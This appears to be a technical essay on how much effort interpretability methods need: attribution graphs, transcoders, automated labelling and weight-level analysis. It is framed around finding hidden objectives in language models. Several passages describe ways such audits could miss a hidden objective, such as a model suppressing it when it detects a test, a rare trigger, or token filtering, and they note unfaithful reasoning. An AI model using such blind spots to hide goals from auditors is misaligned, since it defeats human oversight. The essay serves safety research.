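Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, a trained person can identify key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published the same day, reports that the work takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts with only tens of words.

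These figures are compatible if they describe different stopping points. Ten minutes may be enough to notice the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Labelling and grouping enough features to see the shortcut as well could take an hour or two, and testing the explanation would bring the total to a few hours. This breakdown is plausible but not documented. All the figures come from the organisation that developed the method, and they appear to be impressions rather than timed measurements. Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface for exploring graphs takes some time to master, so newcomers would be slower.

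Longer outputs would take more time to explain. The Dallas graph explains a single token, "Austin". Explaining every token in a 200-token answer would take 200 such graphs, though researchers could make fewer if they could tell which tokens mattered. Anthropic says that scaling to the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning will require a better method and perhaps help from AI to make sense of the results. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since provided some of that help by describing a pipeline that groups features automatically.

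### The cost of a successful explanation

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes two hours, the average cost of a success is

2 hours / 0.25 = 8 hours

This is only a rough guide, partly because failures may take more or less time than successes. With one success in four attempts, the total time per success is h_s + 3h_f, where h_s is the time spent on a success and h_f the time spent on a failure. If researchers spend two hours on a success but give up on a hopeless graph after ten minutes, the total is 2.5 hours. If they spend four hours on each failure, the total is 14 hours. Adding two hours of validation to each success raises the original 8 hours to 10.

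The success rate is also difficult to quantify precisely, according to Lindsey and colleagues. It reflects their own judgement of what counts as satisfying, on prompts they chose, and it probably varies with the task. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model had not planned rhymes in the other poems or the CLT lacked features for the planned words.

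Eight hours is also how long it takes to explain a prompt when researchers can choose which one. Researchers looking for interesting mechanisms can drop a difficult prompt and try another. A developer who needs to know why a model deleted a file has to explain that one output, and if an attempt fails, more hours may not help.

A developer who explains a random sample of prompts to look for a hidden objective can't ignore the failed explanations either. Suppose 1,000 prompts take two hours each, for a total of 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. If only a quarter of the prompts yield an explanation and the rest reveal nothing, the chance *s* of detecting an active objective is at most about 0.25, even if successful explanations never miss one. If the sample then turns up no hidden objective, the upper bound on how often one is active is 1.2% at best. This also assumes that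 the objective is no more common on the prompts that researchers fail to explain.

### How much of the computation a graph captures

A successful explanation still leaves out much of what the model did. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it misses roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLP outputs. A 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer research model has an error of 11.5% and averages 88 active features per token.

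These errors matter more when they build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers and without error nodes to correct it. This version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were very easy for the original to predict. Goodfire reports 59% for GPT-2 small, using a CLT with 589,824 features.

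The same build-up of error explains why one of the 18-layer model's graphs scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 for replacement. If 80% of the input to every node comes from features, only 0.8² = 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of error, and 41% along a four-step path. In a different example, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. Raising the completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, to the power of these lengths predicts replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the 0.61 and 0.37 that Ameisen and colleagues found. Shorter paths are therefore a large part of the benefit of using a CLT, whose features take more compute.

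*CLT-Forge* reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, at about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. These scores do not show that the problem is solved, because both models are much smaller than those developers now deploy, and the scores depend on the choice of prompts and on how many features are active at once.

Pruning lowers completeness further, but reading every node is a poor use of time. Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph had a completeness of 0.70 with 55 nodes, 0.83 with 137 and 0.87 with 236. The first 82 extra nodes added 0.13 and the next 99 added 0.04, about a quarter as much per node.

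Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure the completeness of the simplified diagrams that readers usually see, because these diagrams often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. The intervention tests for the Dallas diagram are good evidence that the two-step path exists, but they do not show how much of the model's answer depends on it.

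Goodfire's example can be checked in a different way, because other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small picks a year later than the one in the prompt. The graph did contain features that promote later years. It also contained one feature that contributed only when the starting year was 11, and another that favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The second of these still ranked 14th of 137 for influence. Goodfire suggests that combining results from several prompts might remove some of these distractions.

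### Why graphs fail, and what later work has fixed

Many failures come from freezing the attention patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, when the model picks option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B without showing how the model identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

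Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which scores earlier positions and draws most on those with the highest scores. The score depends on the residual stream at the current position *q* and the earlier position *k*:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Writing each x as a sum of features, a constant and an error term splits the score into one term for each pair of features. Researchers can then see which pairs made the head attend to a position. The method also records how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

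On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the information these heads used about "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to positions where "correct answer" features were active, and moving these features to another option changed the model's answer.

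The improvement has drawbacks. With 200 active features at each of two positions, one head's score splits into 40,000 feature pairs. The method also requires training sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features at every layer. Kamath and colleagues used these instead of transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. With autoencoders, however, the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, and a connection may be harder to interpret or apply only to the prompt being studied.

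To explain why an attention head attended to one position, researchers may need to know why it ignored the others. Kamath and colleagues could find important inhibitory effects only by manual inspection. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, still describes the field as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes another way to break down attention scores. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, offers a tool that includes attention in its graphs.

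Error nodes remain even when attention is explained. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could see that the model used "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how it had recognised 1945 as correct. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The prompt was unlike most of the text a CLT learns from. Safety investigators are likely to meet this problem often, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards tend to look unusual.

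Graphs can also miss a feature whose inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question it should have declined, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method requires a second prompt and a good idea of what to compare. The later work on attention does not solve the problem of missing inactive features.

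The last difficulty is that the replacement model becomes less reliable as effects travel through more layers. Over short distances it does fairly well. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. In a broader test on the 18-layer model, researchers disturbed the original and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the agreement fell considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, so a bigger training budget would not necessarily help.

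The successful Dallas interventions are compatible with this because they test coarse predictions. The researchers change whole groups of features at once and mainly check whether other groups, and the answer, move in the expected direction. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect, so they push it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Ameisen and colleagues also typically report results from the layer where the intervention works best. In the broader test, errors in the size of an effect grew much faster than errors in its direction. A graph is therefore better evidence that "Texas" promotes "Austin" than of how strongly it does so.

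## Going from one prompt to many

In the formula F + N·c, each additional prompt takes the same effort, c. In practice, this effort could fall as researchers accumulate labels and recognise mechanisms they have seen before. How far it falls depends on how much of one explanation they can reuse in the next.

### What carries over

Feature labels carry over best from one prompt to another. The transcoder's features are the same for every prompt, so a researcher who has labelled one correctly never has to label it again. Virtual weights are fixed too, and researchers can use them to find part of a mechanism before seeing it on a new prompt. Ameisen and colleagues saw from these weights that the "harmful requests" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku take input from features for many specific kinds of harm. An investigator who finds one of these specific features active on a new prompt already knows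 that some of its influence goes to the "harmful requests" features.

Groups of features carry over less well, because a group reflects what its members do on one prompt. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered there. On a prompt about digital cameras, the features' labels would still apply, but the first letter would probably be irrelevant, so someone would have to regroup the features by hand, which is slow.

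A new prompt can also activate new features when the model is doing something familiar. The twelve "during" prompts, for example, had no active feature in common. This problem, usually called feature splitting, occurs when the transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would see one concept. In a related problem, feature absorption, narrow features activate in place of a broad feature in some of the cases it should cover. A feature might then activate for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, and a researcher could easily label it "American cities".

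A simple model shows how splitting affects the marginal cost. Suppose a transcoder splits a concept into *v* equally common variants, and each prompt activates one at random. After *n* prompts, the chance that the next one activates a variant nobody has labelled is

(1 − 1/v)^n

With 5 equally common variants, the thirteenth prompt would have about a 7% chance of needing a new label after the first 12. With 20 variants, the chance is 54%. Real variants are not equally common, and the rare ones would keep turning up long after the common ones had labels.

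Larger transcoders split concepts more finely, so training a larger one can make each new prompt take more work to read even as it reduces the error. Smaller transcoders have broader features but capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a hierarchy with both broad and narrow features, and they mention "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders as a possible step towards one.

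The developer of probe prompting, the 2025 pipeline for grouping features automatically, measured feature overlap between two prompts for the capital of the state containing a given city, Dallas in one and Oakland in the other. In Gemma 2 2B, only 25 features appeared in both graphs, about 13% of those in the Dallas graph. The overlap was 80% to 92% in the first two layers and at most 50% in the last few. This is only one pair of prompts, but the result suggests that labels for early features are the most reusable. Early features are also among the easiest to label, so reusing their labels saves relatively little work.

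### Addition as the best case

The addition study, which covers 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, is the best evidence that researchers can explain many prompts together. For each feature active at the equals sign, Ameisen and colleagues drew a 100-by-100 grid showing how active it is on every sum. The grid completely describes the feature within this domain. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular total, and a regular lattice means it responds to particular final digits.

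The analysis started with a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes one sum, 36 + 59. The graph has several parallel paths. One works out the final digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes answers ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the answer with varying precision, and one gives roughly 92. Together these paths single out 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

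The researchers call features such as "6 + 9" lookup-table features, and they can explain why the model needs them. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input is a sum of one term from each number:

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must also exceed it, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

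Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the right tens digit and added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, by the same reasoning it should have answered 92, but it answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of each number disrupted the estimates of the total but did not affect the final-digit path.

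The researchers then went from one sum to all of them, using the virtual weights between features active on at least ten sums. For the 18-layer model, they published an interactive graph of the 2,931 features prominent on these problems. These are between 0.03% and 1% of all the features, depending on which of the model's transcoders they used. They still form about 4.3 million possible pairs, but most of the connections made sense given the two features' grids. For example, features for answers ending in 5 take input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

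Features in this graph are reused very often. If the "6 + 9" feature ignores the order of the two numbers, it is relevant to 200 of the 10,000 sums, and one correct label covers them all. The domain made this possible in two ways. Restricting the study to addition removed most of the features that never operate together and whose connections are only interference. It also let the researchers tabulate every feature's activity instead of guessing from examples.

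Labels based on ordinary text were less reliable. The researchers mislabelled the "6 + 9" feature and had trouble telling apart rough-magnitude features of different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but the researchers could not tell whether they really did or whether those inputs were just common in the text. They expect "dozens of gradations of refusal features" to be much harder to separate.

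Few other subjects allow such a table. Adding a third number would raise the count from 10,000 sums to a million, and nobody can list every request a model might refuse. Even for addition, the graph shows only direct connections between features and leaves out those that pass through attention layers.

### Describing graphs automatically

Software might do much of the work that reuse doesn't save. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that traces, groups and labels the parts of many graphs without a person reading them. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated one experiment on the larger Qwen3 32B.

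The pipeline traces the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. It measures how much each neuron contributes to the five most likely next tokens and discards neurons below a threshold. For each remaining neuron, it builds an "attribution profile" on every prompt. The profile records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers, although researchers usually label a neuron from the text immediately around the places where it is active.

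The pipeline then groups neurons with similar profiles. For two neurons on one prompt, let *p* be the similarity of their inputs and *q* the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero. Their combined similarity is the harmonic mean:

2pq / (p + q)

Two neurons might both respond strongly to "Dallas" while one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then *q* is zero, so the combined similarity is zero however alike their inputs are, whereas an ordinary average would be above zero. The pipeline averages the combined similarity over all prompts on which both neurons appear and passes it to a clustering algorithm, but a person chooses the number of groups.

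Finally, one language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's profile from each description alone. The pipeline keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real profile.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's descriptions of eight hand-assembled groups for the Dallas question. For input profiles, the average correlations were almost equal, at 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For effects on the output, the language model did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because its score was the best of 20 attempts and another language model did the scoring.

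On a full set of questions about state capitals, the pipeline formed 64 groups and recovered the two-step path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Switching off the "capital city first token" group made the model answer "Texas". Switching off most other groups had little effect. Arora and colleagues call the labels accurate, but some are unstable. One group is labelled "not[Warwick geography]" in one list and "not[factual answers]" in another. One of the underlying descriptions begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader".

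A more practical test used a prompt that can lead the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The pipeline analysed about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Without any intervention, 28% of answers to the original prompt were harmful. The researchers then switched off or doubled each group on that prompt. The table shows the five groups they highlighted.

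| Automatic label | Harmful answers with group off | Harmful answers with group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two results are impressive. The pipeline found a group that protects against the harmful advice, and another, triggered by the word "ridiculous", that encourages it. The last two labels would mislead a safety investigator. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the labels suggest. One likely reason is that the pipeline traces only the first token of the reply, but the harm depends on the whole answer. Automatic labels therefore need testing by intervention,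 as human ones do.

The pipeline also traced all 10,000 two-digit sums in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine seconds of one GPU's time per graph. At two hours per graph, a person would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to read them all. The 256 resulting groups included a recognisable "sums near 42" group, active when the total is around 40 or 140. But switching off or doubling any single group did not change the model's top answer to 18 + 24. This could be because the model calculates the answer in several ways at once and can do without any one of them, or because the groups don't match the parts it uses, and changing one group at a time cannot show which explanation is right.

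Probe prompting automates less of the work but keeps the transcoder features. A language model lists the concepts in a prompt, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and writes a short test sentence about each. A person checks the concepts, and the software then groups features by which words activate them most in the test sentences. On five prompts, the selected features had an average completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs, but the replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54. The developer had not yet tested the groups by intervention. The method failed on a French prompt until he added French test sentences.

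Researchers could skip the graph by training a language model to translate another model's activations directly into text. Arora and colleagues mention two such projects, by Huang and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues. This translator model could in principle describe an activation as quickly as a language model writes a sentence. But a fluent description could be wrong, and it would not come with a set of connections that researchers could test one by one. Researchers could check the translator by applying it to models in which they had planted objectives, keeping those objectives out of the translator's training data.

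### Cheaper explanations and wider coverage

The 10,000 inputs are all sums, so they cover a tiny part of what people ask a language model. If arithmetic made up 1% of a model's traffic, a perfect account of arithmetic would leave the other 99% unexplained. Reducing the effort per input increases coverage only if researchers use the time saved to study different kinds of input.

This is hard because most of the savings come from similarity between prompts. Explaining one more state capital takes little work when the model uses the same mechanism as for the last one, but it also adds little coverage. ADAG also needs similar prompts to group neurons. It can compare two neurons only on prompts where both appear, and it gives them a similarity of zero if there are none. In a random sample of traffic, many neurons would rarely appear together, so the pipeline would have much less evidence for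 grouping them.

A developer looking for a hidden objective needs a random sample, or one that deliberately includes unusual inputs, so they can expect smaller savings than these studies suggest. Automation may also lower *s*, the chance that an explanation reveals an active objective. The upper bound on the objective's frequency is about 3/(sN), so if *s* falls from 0.25 to 0.01, explaining a hundred times as many prompts lowers the bound only by a factor of four.

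### Long outputs

Making a separate graph for each output token takes a lot of work when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many now do. If each graph took a researcher two hours, explaining a single response with 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Later graphs would also be larger, since each has to include more preceding text.

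Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce this cost by tracing one compressed graph per sentence. They want to detect written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Their method first scores each token by its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it chose that token:

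H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Here p_j is the probability the model gave to token *j* of its vocabulary. The method discards the tokens with the lowest entropy. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. It then keeps a few tokens that score highly on both importance and uncertainty. It traces back from the last of these, using only features at the selected positions.

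In tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the new method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens and used about half the peak memory of an earlier method that traces every token. On a single 80-gigabyte chip, the earlier method ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the new method reduced the running time by 68% and 47%.

Making one graph per sentence would save human readers more time. If sentences averaged 25 tokens, the 5,000-token response would need 200 graphs, or 400 hours at two hours each. Shen and colleagues' system doesn't require anyone to read the graphs. A second neural network compresses them, and the system measures how far the compressed graphs differ from a similar representation of the written sentences. It correctly classified 69% to 78% of responses as faithful or unfaithful, depending on the dataset, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged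 only the written text. A developer could use a detector like this to choose which responses to examine more closely, but someone would still have to explain what the model was doing in them.

Selecting tokens by uncertainty could also cause a developer to miss a hidden objective. The model may produce the tokens that serve that objective with high confidence, and the first filter removes high-confidence tokens.

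## Measuring the work of explaining every weight

Even a fully automated tracer explains only the inputs it is given. Explaining the whole model has to start from the weights, and most of the total work, n·d + m·k, comes from *m*, the number of connections. Researchers have measured *m*, and how far they can reduce it, on models much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why there are so many connections

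Every transcoder feature *t* has an encoder vector e_t, which picks out the direction in the residual stream that makes it active. Every feature *s* also has decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the MLP outputs. In a CLT, *s* has one decoder vector d_s^ℓ for its own layer ℓ_s and one for each later layer. The virtual weight from *s* to a feature *t* in a later layer ℓ_t measures how far the directions that *s* writes match the direction that *t* reads:

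V_st = e_t · (d_s^(ℓ_s) + … + d_s^(ℓ_t − 1))

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every feature connects to every feature in every later layer. With *n* features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Features in the same layer have no direct connection, but if an 18-layer model has the same number of features in each layer, excluding these pairs removes only about one in 18, and the count still grows with n².

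The formula also leaves out attention, where every head adds its own weights for each pair of features.

### Interference in a toy model

Many of these connections exist only because features share space. To study them, Olah and colleagues trained a toy model in July 2025 that has to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them on the other side:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here *x* lists the activations of the 100 features, each active 2% of the time, *h* is the 20-number summary, and *b* is a bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since the model only has to copy its input, each feature should ideally connect to itself with strength 1, and the other 9,900 connections should be zero. The actual connections are the entries of U = WᵀW, which cannot match this ideal because the input passes through only 20 dimensions.

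We can calculate how far they must fall short. Suppose each feature connects to itself with strength 1. The diagonal entries of U then add up to 100, and so do U's eigenvalues. At most 20 of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The squares of all 10,000 entries of U have the same sum, and the diagonal supplies only 100 of it. The other 9,900 entries must supply at least 400, so their typical size is at least √(400/9,900), or about 0.2. Every feature therefore has one real connection and 99 spurious ones, typically at least about a fifth as strong.

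Real connections are not always this much larger than spurious ones, so researchers can't simply ignore the small ones. Olah and colleagues built a more realistic toy model, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and perform a more complicated calculation than copying. In this model, the real and spurious weights overlapped in size. They had seen a similar overlap in an actual one-layer language model, in the weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text.

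They propose two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have if features did not have to share space. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone does not raise the model's loss, the error that training minimises. The definitions can disagree when, for example, a connection has strength 0.7 but would ideally have strength 1. The first definition treats the missing 0.3 as interference, whereas the second counts the whole weight as real because the model does worse without it.

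Both definitions are impractical to apply to every weight in a large model. To find the ideal weights, researchers would have to write out the full matrix of connections and train it on a large amount of data. For the 450 trillion pairs in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, storing the matrix alone would take about 900 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A billion features would take about a million terabytes. Measuring the effect on the loss avoids the storage problem but requires a separate test for each pair, and Olah and colleagues suspect that this would take even more compute. They suggest applying the definitions to a few weights in a real model and using the results to check methods that take less compute.

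They also think that people concerned with safety can probably ignore interference weights, because the model gains nothing from them, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. However, a hidden objective that training had strengthened should consist mainly of real weights, which is a reason to set interference weights aside. Deciding which weights are real is difficult because the practical tests all depend on a sample of data.

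### Using which features are active together

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights join features that are never active together in millions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues used this to filter the weights. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies each virtual weight by the average activation of *s*, counting only the tokens on which *t* is also active:

ERA_st = V_st · E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

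E is the average over a sample of text, and the last factor is 1 when *t* is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose *s* has an activation of 2 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. If it has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a feature that is active on half of those tokens, the ERA is 0.5 × 2 × 0.0005 = 0.0005. If it has a larger virtual weight of 0.9 to another feature, but the two are never active on the same token, the ERA for that connection is 0.

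ERA favours connections to features that are often active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) corrects for this by dividing by the average activation of *t*:

TWERA_st = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

The result is the average amount that *s* contributes to *t*, with the most weight on tokens where *t* is strongly active.

Both corrections can miss inhibition. When *s* suppresses *t* completely, a_t is zero, so the token adds nothing to either score. If the familiar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku always suppressed the "can't answer" features completely, ERA and TWERA would both give this connection a score of zero, although it explains why the model answers. Similarly, if a model detects tests and suppresses its hidden objective during them, the filtered account could omit the connection by which a "this is a test" feature switches off the objective.

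A score of zero may also mean only that the sample was too small. With 235 active features, a token provides evidence about roughly 27,500 pairs. Even if no pair appeared twice, a billion tokens would cover less than a tenth of the 450 trillion pairs.

### A one-layer transformer, weight by weight

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made the most thorough measurement of interference in a trained language model, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They chose a model small enough for tests that take a lot of compute. It has one layer, four attention heads, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP layer and then multiplied out all the virtual weights.

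| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to output tokens | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21 million |
| Features to output tokens | 17 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set where each head attends | 105 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention, to output tokens | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention, to features | 84 million |
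| Total | 331 million |

The account therefore starts with more than 100 times as many weights as the model has parameters. Over four fifths of them are attention weights, because every head needs its own set. A single-layer model has no connections between transcoder features, but in a deeper model these would make up much of the total.

Turner and colleagues ask two questions about each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. For a weight *w* that leads directly to an output token,

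effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

Here *s* is the activation of the weight's source and *p* is the probability the model gives to the output token. A large weight can have little effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely. For example, p(1 − p) is 0.21 when *p* is 0.3, but about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.0001.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because the other routes to the output give "utions" little support. None of the routes ranks "E" first, but it is the only continuation that all of them score fairly highly.

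The effect of removing such a weight on the loss at one token is

change in loss = ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if the output token is the correct one

change in loss = ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), if it is not

Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", only the second line applies. That line is always negative for a positive weight, so removing the weight can only improve the model's predictions on that data. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks, "T" came first and "E" second. This is good evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models, and it does not depend on a transcoder, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

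Other cases were less clear. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were already the useful ones. For a feature that responds mostly to the ends of French words, the largest weights promoted Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights down but left harmful weights mixed with helpful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model, the most effective were all helpful, but the middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful weights.

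Effectiveness handles inhibition better than ERA and TWERA do. To measure the effectiveness of a weight that leads to a feature, Turner and colleagues remove the weight's contribution, recalculate whether the feature would be active, and take the difference. This helped them explain a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text and contribute little more than a constant. The most effective weights were negative ones from other kinds of white space. Attention signals that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to an ordinary space.

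To see how many weights the model needs, Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model's loss is normally 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random. An increase of 0.01 means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 99% of the weights, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

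Measuring helpfulness directly did not yield a much shorter list. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, or about 158 million weights in the whole model. Many of these estimates are close to zero, but tens of millions are clearly positive. Keeping only the most helpful weights would shorten the list. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%. Both counts exceed the model's 2.9 million parameters. At one minute each, interpreting even the 8 million would take one person about 67 working years.

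The tests also take a lot of compute. Most weights help on some tokens and do harm on others, so Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate how helpful each sampled weight was. A shortcut works for weights that lead directly to output tokens, but not for the other 210 million or so. Testing each of those separately on a billion tokens would require processing about two billion times as many tokens as the model saw in training. Turner and colleagues do not expect either measure to scale well to frontier models, except perhaps for weights that lead to the output, and they call for better versions of substitutes that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

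These results are less useful for finding a hidden objective than for learning how a model usually works, because effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text. If removing some weights raised the loss by 10 nats on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.00001 nats, a thousandth of the increase that the 70% cut allows. The cut could therefore delete a rarely triggered objective without anyone noticing. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on 537 million tokens and found that about 16 million weights had none. If an objective depended on features that are active only after a trigger that doesn't appear in those tokens, its connections would also score zero and be among the first removed.

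Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering would not solve the problem, because so many of the remaining weights are helpful. They recommend looking for a better basis, meaning a different set of units for describing the model. For instance, a single rule that word-ending tokens lead to word-beginning tokens might replace many separate weights between individual tokens.

A basis can shorten an explanation and still misrepresent how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this problem in a toy model whose true mechanism is known. A CLT can rewrite a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step calculations, which gives the right outputs but hides the intermediate steps. The shorter paths that gave CLT graphs their better replacement scores may therefore skip some steps that the model takes.

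### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for a better basis in the model's weights by writing them as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), did this mainly for toy models, though other researchers applied SPD to part of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a full four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a successor called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

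VPD splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate *g* is right, multiplying the subcomponent by any number between *g* and 1 should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 should therefore be safe to remove or scale down, even when other unimportant subcomponents are removed or scaled down by different amounts. SPD tests this with random multipliers, and VPD also searches for the combination of multipliers that does the most damage.

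The strict test is necessary because a useless decomposition could pass an easier one. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example, each producing the right output on its own example. Using one component at a time would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. This scheme fails the strict test because the components interfere with each other when switched on together.

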